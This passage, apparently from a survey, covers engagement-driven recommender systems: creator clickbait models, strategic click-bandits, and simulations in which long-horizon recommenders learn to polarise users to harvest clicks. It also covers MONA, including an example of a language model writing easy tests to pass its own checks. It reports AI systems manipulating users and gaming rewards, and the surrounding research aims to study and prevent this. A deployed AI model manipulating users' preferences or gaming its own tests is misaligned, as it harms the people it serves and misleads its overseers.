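user's horizon > r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer)

Each r is the reward the user gets from that kind of music. The user must look more than two steps ahead if the rewards are 10 and 5, and more than ten if they are 10 and 9, even though the user then loses less reward on each wrong song. A user with a shorter horizon gives in, and the app keeps playing the singer.

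The algorithm's own horizon does not appear in this formula, so the user needs foresight even against a myopic recommender.

Users can steer the algorithm more easily if they can send a signal that slightly lowers their own reward. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 9, the singer's songs hold the user twice as long as calm music, and pressing a button to show disinterest lowers the user's reward by 1. The required planning horizon falls from 10 steps to 6.5. X's "not interested" option is probably a signal of this kind. Shirali's results assume that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so steering may be harder for real users. The model also leaves out the people who make the content.

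### Creators who invest in quality and in tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model those people. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality to put into it and how much gaming, meaning tricks such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In the paper's simplest example:

engagement = quality + gaming

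creator's cost = quality + k × gaming

user's utility = quality − gaming/t + b

The effort needed per unit of gaming, k, is between 0 and 1, so a trick takes less effort than an equal amount of quality to gain engagement. A user with a larger t is more tolerant of tricks, and b is the utility a user gets from an item made with no effort on either tricks or quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those that give the user non-negative utility, and a creator earns 1 for being shown.

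Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. Tricks are an easier way to win than quality, so creators use as many as users will tolerate. To use more, they have to add quality so that users still find the item worthwhile. As a result, if all users are alike and tricks take some effort, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer. A careful investigation may therefore carry a lurid headline to beat other careful investigations.

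Immorlica and colleagues check this against survey data on tweets from 1,730 Twitter users, using likes as a measure of quality. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. These correlations are weak support for the theory, because anger may attract likes by itself.

Counterintuitively, the average quality of what users consume falls as gaming becomes more expensive. Suppose t = 1 and b = 0, so that each unit of gaming needs one unit of quality to make up for it. A creator will spend at most 1, the value of being shown. If gaming is free, all of that can go into quality. If k = 0.5, each unit of quality comes with 0.5 of spending on gaming, so quality can't exceed 0.67. With two creators, the average quality consumed is 0.67 when gaming is free and 0.44 when k = 0.5.

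Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would no longer have to spend effort working out how to game them. But users in this example gain nothing at either value of k, because the tricks cancel out the quality, and the theorem covers only tricks that take less effort than quality. If k rose above 1, creators in the example would drop the tricks, average quality would return to 0.67, and users would get the full benefit. A weak crackdown on clickbait could therefore lower quality, while a strong one could help a great deal.

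Engagement ranking can also leave users worse off than random recommendations. If users are all alike and b is positive, random recommendations give creators no reason to invest in quality or tricks, so each user gets utility b. Under engagement ranking, competition pushes utility below b, and to zero if tricks take no effort. When users differ in their tolerance, either system can be better for them. Ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators who each aim at a small group of users invest little.

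Random recommendations look good here only because users get some value from content made without effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an algorithm that considers only relevance gives creators no reason to make an effort. Quality collapses, and viewers who expect this don't engage. Creators need some reward for attracting an audience, but what the platform counts as success matters a lot.

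### Items that choose their own click rates

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, put publishers into a bandit problem, which they call the strategic click-bandit. Each item has a fixed value to people who click on it, μ, and its publisher chooses its click rate, s, by writing a more or less enticing description. Publishers want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but it also wants descriptions to match what people find. One formula for the platform's payoff is:

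payoff = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

With λ = 5, the platform's ideal click rate is 1.1 times the item's value. An item worth 0.8 should have a click rate of 0.88, which gives a payoff of 0.672 each time the platform shows it. If the publisher writes a description that makes everyone who sees it click (s = 1), the payoff falls to 0.6.

A platform that ignores incentives fails here even if it knows every click rate and every value. Suppose it always shows the item with the highest payoff. The second-best item, worth 0.7, can offer a payoff of at most about 0.51, so the best item's publisher can raise its click rate to 1 and still win with a payoff of 0.6. The platform loses about 0.07 in every round, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More data wouldn't help, because the publisher would still have no reason to choose a lower click rate.

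UCB-S, the algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, gives publishers a reason to keep an item's click rate in line with its value. Ordinary UCB (upper confidence bound) gives uncertain options a bonus, as LinUCB does. UCB-S applies this bonus to the value after the click and adds a screening rule. If the data show with high confidence that an item's click rate is out of line with its value, the algorithm permanently removes the item. If it has removed every item, it picks among them at random.

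The threat of removal works best on good items, because they lose the most if removed. With K items and T rounds, the platform's total loss in any equilibrium grows roughly as √(KT), so quadrupling the number of rounds about doubles the loss. In simulations, four items adjusted their click rates after every 50,000 rounds. Under ordinary UCB, all four rates stayed close to 1. Under UCB-S, the best item settled near its ideal rate, while the weaker ones stayed further from theirs. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first, because it removed exaggerated items and ended up choosing at random.

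To run UCB-S, a platform has to measure how much value people get after they click and decide what click rate that value justifies. Publishers may also mislead the system by misreporting an item's features, as in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024). For example, a publisher might tag a rant as news analysis.

Platforms can also change what publishers earn. In April 2026, X said it was reducing payouts to accounts that post clickbait, though the posts might stay up, according to TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026). X later announced that it would phase out revenue sharing from September 8 in favour of rewards for original content, according to Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026).

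### The supply-side explanation

These models of publishers suggest a rival explanation for provocative feeds. Publishers may have learned that provocative wording gets clicks and filled the feed with provocative posts, while the ranker may have learned nothing about wording.

In one example from the strategic click-bandit, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a platform that knows each item's value and always shows the most valuable one, regardless of click rates. That item's publisher still makes the description as enticing as possible, raising the click rate to 1, because the publisher earns from each click and can't lose its place.

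Clementson (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that interprets existing research. Clementson argues that ranking systems reward some messages, so people who post learn "what travels", and the information available to everyone gradually changes. On this view, experiments that find little effect on readers' beliefs over a few months could miss a serious effect on what people write.

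Publishers' beliefs about the ranker can influence their behaviour even when those beliefs are wrong. For *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin hostile comments to the top of their own comment sections. Some did so partly because they believed recommendation algorithms reward controversy, and the researchers point out that this belief motivates creators whether or not it is true. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) cite other research in which creators who thought algorithms favour provocative content adjusted what they made.

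In an intermediate case, a ranker has no wording feature but still selects for wording. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) notes that predicted engagement rates are mostly historical engagement rates. A ranker that relies on these rates will favour provocative wording if provocative posts have drawn more clicks. Readers' reactions can also feed back into the ranking without publishers changing anything. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, model a loop between user behaviour and visibility in which giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

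### Telling the two causes apart

The simplest test is to compare the feed with the candidates it was drawn from. In this invented example, the feed looks the same in the last two rows:

| | Provocative share of candidates | Provocative share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 20% |
| Publishers change their writing | 60% | 60% |
| Ranker favours provocative posts | 20% | 60% |

An outsider who saw only the feed would find that provocative posts had tripled in both cases. Comparing the feed with the candidate posts shows whether the ranker was responsible. Outsiders rarely have the full list of candidates, but they can instead compare the ranked feed with a chronological one from the same period, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

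To rule out an effect of subject or author, a researcher could give the ranker two versions of the same post with different wording. A ranker that uses the text might score them differently immediately, while one that relies on past clicks would score them the same until people had reacted to both. Timing can also help identify the cause. If a platform changes its ranker overnight, a jump in provocative posts the next morning probably comes from the ranker, whereas a slow rise over several months may come from publishers.

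A chronological feed still reflects engagement ranking, though, because it contains posts by people who have spent years learning what gets attention. In the table's second row, the comparison would find no amplification even if publishers had changed their writing because of the ranker. The comparison can therefore show that a ranker selects provocative posts, but it can't rule out that the ranker encouraged publishers to write them.

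Researchers can measure that encouragement by holding the ranker fixed and letting the writers adapt. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulation of AI search, where a language model ranked documents on six kinds of subject. In each of 20 rounds, the simulation identified features that distinguished the top 10% of documents, and another language model rewrote about 29% of the rest to include those features. A third model judged quality.

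At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better. By the end, this correlation had weakened in all six areas, although average quality stayed about the same in several of them and rose in one. As a control, the team had documents rewritten towards random features instead. For news, the correlation between resembling the winners and quality fell by 0.104 in the main simulation and by 0.036 in the control. For debate, it fell by 0.065 in the main simulation and rose by 0.014 in the control. This suggests that rewriting documents to rank higher, and not just rewriting them repeatedly, weakened the correlation.

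The simulated writers could see unusually clearly what the ranker rewarded, and the ranker was a language model, not a click predictor. A closer test would be to stop rewarding randomly chosen publishers on a real platform for clicks and see whether their headlines become less sensational.

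## Simulations of short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders

Feeds can change their readers as well as their writers. Someone who sees angry posts about immigration every day may come to care more about the subject and then click on more of those posts. A long-horizon recommender could gain by causing that change, while a one-step recommender could cause it only as a side effect. Outsiders can't change a live feed's horizon and observe the effect on its users, so much of the evidence about the difference comes from simulations.

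### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like to click on, and adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quoted the passage and asked whether anyone had evidence that this was already happening.

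An invented example shows why a predictable user might click more. Suppose a reader clicks 30% of left-wing articles and 30% of right-wing ones. If the feed turns this reader into a partisan who clicks 60% of left-wing articles and 5% of right-wing ones, the average click rate across the two types rises only from 30% to 32.5%. But the feed can now show only left-wing articles and get twice as many clicks as before. Both the partisan and a reader who ignores everything are easy to predict, so both benefit a system judged on accuracy, but only the partisan benefits one judged on clicks.

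A one-step ranker has no incentive to change the reader, because the extra clicks arrive only after the reader has changed. It never picks the trailer over the ordinary video for the same reason. Russell's argument therefore holds only if the recommender has a horizon longer than one step, or an outer loop supplies one. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, read it as a claim about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Russell also described a process with many steps in a later interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), saying that nudging somebody "hundreds of times a day for days on end" can move their beliefs and preferences a long way.

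A user named reallyeli, who replied to zdgroff, preferred a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it, even if the algorithm gains nothing from planning the change. Reallyeli guessed that even if extreme content did not make people more predictable, training would still select a model that showed it, because such content also gets clicks in the short term.

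The original poster, zdgroff, also doubted that current algorithms could exploit the delayed effect. zdgroff reasoned that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be lost in the noise, or be tiny next to the gain from showing them what they already want to click. Another commenter thought the pressure would be strong if preferences are malleable and algorithms are good enough to detect it. Neither side had measurements, but some of the disagreement is about how training works, which small simulations can help clarify.

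### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A feed can change its audience by driving some people away, or change what the remaining people click on. Even one exposure could plausibly change what people click on, because psychologists have found that seeing a fake news story once makes it seem more accurate. The shift can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers about imminent collisions makes many of its own predictions false, as its designers intend.

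In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. For example, a feed could make its predictions more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. That incentive is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden from a one-step learner, but an outer loop that compares several learners after a week of use can reveal it. Even then, the learner may not act on the incentive, perhaps because it has too little data or because improving its predictions in the ordinary way raises its performance more.

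This makes hidden incentives difficult to study in a realistic system. If a feed doesn't drive anyone away, the incentive may be hidden, or the learner may be bad at exploiting it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", which are problems so simple that a learner should exploit a delayed gain if its training reveals one.

In the supervised test, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it in the next round. A learner that minimizes only the current round's error should keep guessing zero. If it starts guessing more than 0.5, it fails the test, because it is making the world easier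 to predict by making its current predictions less accurate.

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which gives future rewards no weight, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to get more later.

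Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of a few steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations and with short intervals, even though the outer loop was the only change and the performance measure stayed the same.

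Part of the explanation is that the outer loop compares learners on results that accumulate over several rounds. But some learners failed even when the loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent's current policy is correlated with its last move. An agent that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 each round, and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so comparing them on only one round can still favour the cooperator. To separate the two explanations, the team tried a different outer loop that maximised the sum of recent rewards. It produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one round.

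The correlation can produce non-myopic behavior even without an outer loop. The team also tested Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, which should be completely myopic. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It had no information about its previous move, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and one made-up memory of defecting; without those, it always learned to defect.

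Something similar could happen in a feed. Suppose a recommender keeps showing people a series, and each episode makes them more interested in the next. A click predictor that ignores users' histories would attribute the high click rate to the series itself and keep promoting it. It would be exploiting an audience that its earlier choices had built, without having planned to build one. A predictor that used viewing history could avoid this mistake, because it could compare people who had watched the same number of episodes.

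### The toy recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment is closer to Russell's claim. It simulates a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network chooses the top article. The network is trained by supervised learning to predict which article that user will select. Showing an article to a type of user always increases that type's interest in the topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

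The team ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial used 20 learners. Population-based training added an outer loop that selected learners for accuracy every 10 steps. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

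A more accurate recommender might change its users more because it shows them more of what they like, so the team also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users more than ordinary ones did only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. If this pattern held on real platforms, a weak model could pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail. But the result comes from one small network in a simulation designed to make users change, and it held only when the audience could change faster than people's interests.

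The team proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop no longer favours this behaviour. In a feed, this would mean rotating rankers among groups of users. By contrast, a three-month A/B test in which each person keeps the same ranker evaluates each ranker on users it has spent three months influencing.

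Context swapping brought failures close to the ordinary level in both unit tests, although agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time with ten learners and the shortest interval. In the toy recommender, however, it barely affected how much users changed under the outer loop, and it seemed to slow learning without one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it failed there because the copies diverge. A ranker suited to a copy with mostly sports fans is poorly suited to one with mostly followers of politics.

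These experiments show that myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic system. They provide less evidence about how strongly a real company's choices select for long-term influence. Population-based training copies the learned parameters of successful models every few steps, whereas a team that compares two rankers for three months makes one choice between two models. Failures increased with larger populations and shorter intervals, which suggests that a single A/B test exerts much weaker pressure. The pressure may be stronger on a platform that has run thousands of these tests over ten years.

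### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which the recommender has a long horizon. They define user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions, through its recommendations, as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Their formal test compares the policy a system has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend something different, the system counts as exploiting user tampering. This is close to the comparison that reallyeli had proposed two years earlier. A weakness of the test is that it might also flag a one-step ranker that had only kept up with readers whose tastes had changed.

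In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises partisan users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

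The recommender, trained with Q-learning, learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It mostly recommended centrist articles to a centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change. It used the same three phases on partisan users who weren't included in its training.

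To see how this can increase total clicks, suppose eight opposing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's click rate to 75%. Those eight articles get 0.8 clicks on average, and the remaining 22 get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A one-step recommender with accurate estimates of the user's tastes would show 30 left-wing articles and get 12 clicks. It would never show the opposing articles, so it would not change the user's politics.

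That result depends on what polarises people. If seeing articles from their own side made people more extreme, the one-step recommender would polarise the strong-left user with every recommendation. It would choose each article only to get the current click, since a short horizon removes the reason to change the user for the sake of later clicks, but the user might end up just as partisan.

A crude alternative earned about as much reward as the learned strategy. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then kept recommending whichever had done best so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy when a comparable and mostly harmless one was available. The result could also be reassuring, because an operator might be able to give up manipulation without losing many clicks.

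### Side effects of a short horizon

Before researchers studied long horizons, they simulated ordinary recommenders and found side effects that do not require planning ahead. Chaney and colleagues found in 2018 that retraining a recommender on choices influenced by its earlier recommendations made users behave more alike without making them better off. Jiang and colleagues modelled in 2019 how a feed and a user's interests can push each other to extremes. Mansoury and colleagues found in 2020 that repeated retraining could increase a recommender's bias towards popular items.

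In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cite the three studies as evidence that myopic systems can also influence users in systematically undesirable ways. They also note that such simulations usually rely on hand-written rules about users. This limits what we can conclude from the results about real feeds. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed.

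The 2022 simulation directly compares short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders. It represents a user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and engagement is highest when an item points in the same direction. Users begin near 130 degrees and gradually adjust their preferences to suit what they expect the feed to offer. This rule is adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. At most points on the circle, users choose fairly randomly, but near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, they choose more decisively. A recommender can get more engagement from decisive users, so it gains by moving users to 270 degrees.

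The team trained a one-step policy (discount factor 0) and a long-horizon policy (discount factor 0.99). They measured the engagement each policy got, then rescored the same choices by users' initial preferences and by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. A policy scores badly on these last two measures if users end up choosing things they would not otherwise have wanted.

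| | One-step | Long-horizon | One-step, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Judged by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy got about 31% more engagement than the one-step policy, but its combined score was 35% lower. It concentrated users in one small region of the circle, far from where they had started. The one-step policy pushed them in the same direction, though less strongly. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees.

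The experiment trained both policies with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, so it isolates the effect of the horizon and doesn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning. A recommender that accurately predicts clicks and ranks items by those predictions should behave much like the one-step policy, but the experiment didn't test this.

Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they write that not all real settings will have this property. If people were equally decisive everywhere on the circle, a recommender would gain less by moving them, and the gap between the two policies might be much smaller.

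The last two columns of the table show policies trained on the combined measure instead of on engagement alone. The longer horizon did better, scoring 16.05 against 12.90. A system that looks ahead can avoid unwanted changes as well as cause them, if its objective penalises those changes. Limiting the horizon is therefore a fairly crude safeguard, most useful when the operator doesn't know how to write a better objective. The combined measure is also far from perfect, because it treats almost any departure from the two sets of reference preferences as bad. It would penalise a feed that introduced someone to jazz, even if they were grateful for it.

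Platforms can't observe users' preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model estimated a combined score of 8.91 for the ordinary long-horizon policy and 14.87 for the penalised one. The true scores were 6.33 and 16.05. The model underestimated the difference but got the order right, which suggests that a company might be able to spot a harmful recommender before releasing it. Real people would be harder to model than the simulated users, who were represented as points on a circle.

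### Exploiting users without changing them

A recommender can also get people to choose things they like less without changing their preferences. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) studies this with the decoy effect, in which an option looks better next to a similar but worse one. For example, a slow, cheap train may seem more attractive beside one that is slower and more expensive.

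The benchmark first shows each simulated user every item on its own to find the user's favourites. It then records how many items users click and what share of those clicks go to favourites. In an example with three ways to travel, users click 25.6% of the items in a list that leads with their favourite, and half of those clicks go to the favourite. When the list instead leads with a less preferred option and its decoy, users click 26.4% of the items, but only 24% of the clicks go to the favourite. A ranker that maximised clicks would choose the second list, even though the gain is only 0.8 percentage points.

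Zhu and colleagues then tested whether supervised rankers learn to do this from logged data. Among them were DeepFM, which scores each item separately, and SetRank, which takes in the whole list and so can represent how one item affects the appeal of another. The team generated some of the training lists with a rule that used decoys and the rest with a rule that ranked items by the user's initial preferences. As the proportion of decoy lists increased, both rankers got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. This shift was gradual for DeepFM but sudden for SetRank, occurring when around half of the lists used decoys. When all of the lists used decoys, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM and a smaller share of them on favourites.

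A second experiment used simulated users trained on a log of real searches. Half of the training lists came from a "greedy" rule that tried every possible order and picked the one with the most clicks:

| Ranking method | Items clicked | Clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| Greedy rule | 23.2% | 55.0% |

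The two supervised rankers got slightly more clicks than a ranking by initial preferences, but a noticeably smaller share of their clicks went to favourites. Some of that gap could come from ordinary prediction errors, since a ranker that misjudges people's tastes also shows them fewer favourites. Another ranker, LambdaFM, got fewer clicks than SetRank and a lower share of them on favourites. The greedy rule's results are clearer evidence that the order of a list can increase clicks while directing a smaller share of them to what people prefer.

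Of these simulations, this one is the closest to one-step manipulation, because the system gains from the list on the screen without needing any later effect. It supports the claim that supervised rankers can learn such patterns, including the whole-page trick that a ranker of news stories might use to get "unbiased" labels. But the researchers put the manipulative lists into the training data themselves, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the data mattered more than the choice of ranker in the travel experiment. A real platform's logs would contain decoys by accident, and perhaps because earlier rankers had favoured them, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would appear.

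Click predictors can also learn longer-term strategies from their training data. In another simulation, half of the logs came from a planner that looked up to 20 rounds ahead and steered people towards topics that would keep them on the platform. The planner got fewer clicks than a ranking by initial interests for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth. Zhu and colleagues trained two click predictors on the mixed logs. The one that used people's recent clicks behaved more like the planner. Of its clicks, 32% were on favourites, compared with 53% for the simpler predictor, and it changed people's preferences about twice as much. Neither predictor planned ahead. The one that used recent clicks may have behaved more like the planner because the logs recorded people clicking on the planner's chosen topics after it had built up their interest.

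### Causal diagrams and removing incentives

Engineers who want to remove an incentive need to know how it works. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the recommendation problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect a system's decisions, the things they affect, and the system's reward. They identify two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded response → reward

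recommendation → later interests → later response → reward

They worry about the path through later interests because it gives the system what they call an instrumental control incentive over the user's interests. If changing those interests in a particular way would also bring more clicks later, the system has an instrumental goal to change them that way. It could then learn user tampering, though it won't necessarily.

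Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing proposals for stopping AI systems from tampering with their own reward functions don't transfer to recommenders. These proposals require that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no effect on what the system observes next. In a feed, that quantity is the user's interests, and a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on those interests.

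A proposal that Kasirzadeh and Evans credit to Tom Everitt and colleagues could work in principle. The operator models what the user currently likes, then rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts rather than the user's actual later clicks. Changing the user's interests would then bring no reward. But if someone took up politics on their own, the feed would keep showing them what they used to like. To avoid this, the operator would have to tell natural changes apart from the recommender's influence, and data pooled from many users may not make that possible, because the feed has already influenced most of them. The recommender could also still change people as a side effect. For example, removing the incentive to anger readers won't help much if every available post makes them angrier.

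The proposal does little about one-step manipulation either. A provocative headline works through the shorter kind of path, from a recommendation to a recorded response to a reward, which Kasirzadeh and Evans describe as intended and safe. Even a recommender with a perfect model of a reader's original preferences will rank the headline first if the reader was always more likely to click it.

### Myopia as a safety property

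AI safety researchers have also proposed short horizons for systems other than recommenders. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*, 2025) to address multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks useful for the future.

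In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the model got no credit for how an easy test would help it later, so it had no reason to write one unless the overseer approved. This didn't require the overseer to recognise the trick.

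Applied to a feed, MONA would remove the incentive behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's three-phase strategy, because the recommender would get no credit in the second half of the session for having shown opposing articles earlier. The overseer could restore some benefits of a long horizon, for example by approving the beginner's guide to astronomy that a pure click ranker would neglect. But if the operator kept whichever version held users' attention longest over several months, that selection could bring back the incentive MONA removed, as population-based training did in the unit tests.

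MONA offers no such protection against one-step reward hacks. If an action gets a high reward immediately, a myopic learner will find it, so the outcome depends on whether the reward is a good one. In the earlier headline example, where the click rates were 6% and 4%, an overseer who noticed that most readers were disappointed would have to lower the provocative headline's score by more than 0.02 to reverse the order. If the overseer were a model trained to predict clicks, it would probably keep the same order.

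## Experiments on wording and on models trained to attract clicks

The simulated users clicked on certain items because researchers had programmed them to. On a real platform, a ranker can exploit provocative wording only if people react to it more than to plainer wording. Experiments can test this directly, and the largest collection comes from a publisher that wanted to maximize clicks.

### Thirty thousand headline tests

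Upworthy, a US website founded in 2012, grew quickly by packaging stories to spread on social media. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one at random and counting the clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive contains 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. In total, the site assigned a visitor to a version about 538 million times.

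When versions of an article differ only in their headline and have the same audience, any difference in clicks must come from the headline or from chance. In ordinary feed logs, the effect of wording is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

Psychologists had reasons to expect either positive or negative headlines to do better. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a study of online headline experiments, contrasts the "Pollyanna hypothesis" that people tend to use positive language with evidence that bad events affect attention and memory more than good ones do.

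Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) tested the question on the archive in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They developed their hypotheses on a small part of the data and received the rest only after a journal had accepted their plan, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

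In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was 1.39%, so an extra negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. The gap between the two invented headlines in the earlier example, with click rates of 4% and 6%, was much larger.

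A publisher would need about a million impressions of each headline to detect such a small difference between two of them, but most of Upworthy's headlines got a few thousand. A single test therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of one gloomy word, though a model could learn that effect from thousands of tests.

The result held with two other dictionaries and when the team excluded tests in which the image varied. It was strongest for stories about government and the economy. It also appeared on a site that marketed itself as a source of positive news, where readers presumably expected positive stories.

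### Anger, simple words and missing facts

Robertson and colleagues had also predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would each attract clicks, but only sadness words did. The effects below come from several regressions, and each is the change in the odds of a click when a feature of the headline increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
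|---|---|
| Length | +4% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Sadness words | +0.7% |
| Anger words | No clear effect |
| Complexity | −0.4% |
| Fear words | −0.7% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Joy words | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

The result for anger counts against the idea that click predictors learn to promote angry posts, but doesn't rule it out. A further test could not establish that the effect of anger was negligible, and an exploratory analysis of 24 mixed emotions linked outrage and disapproval to higher click rates. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. If so, a model trained to predict replies or reposts might learn to favour anger even if a click predictor trained on the same posts learns to ignore it.

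The evidence that simple wording attracts clicks is weaker than the evidence for negative wording. Robertson and colleagues measured complexity with the Gunning Fog index, which rises with long sentences and long words. More complex headlines got slightly fewer clicks in their main analysis. When they let the effects of positive and negative words differ between tests, the effect of complexity was too small to distinguish from zero. Longer headlines got more clicks in both analyses.

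Upworthy was famous for curiosity-gap headlines, which leave out something the reader wants to know. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gives an example from the archive. One headline said that a woman thought "this superhero" had a mental illness, and 1.20% of visitors clicked it. Another named him as Batman, and 0.27% clicked. The missing name may explain part of the difference, but the losing headline also ended with a question, and the researchers chose the pair partly for that reason.

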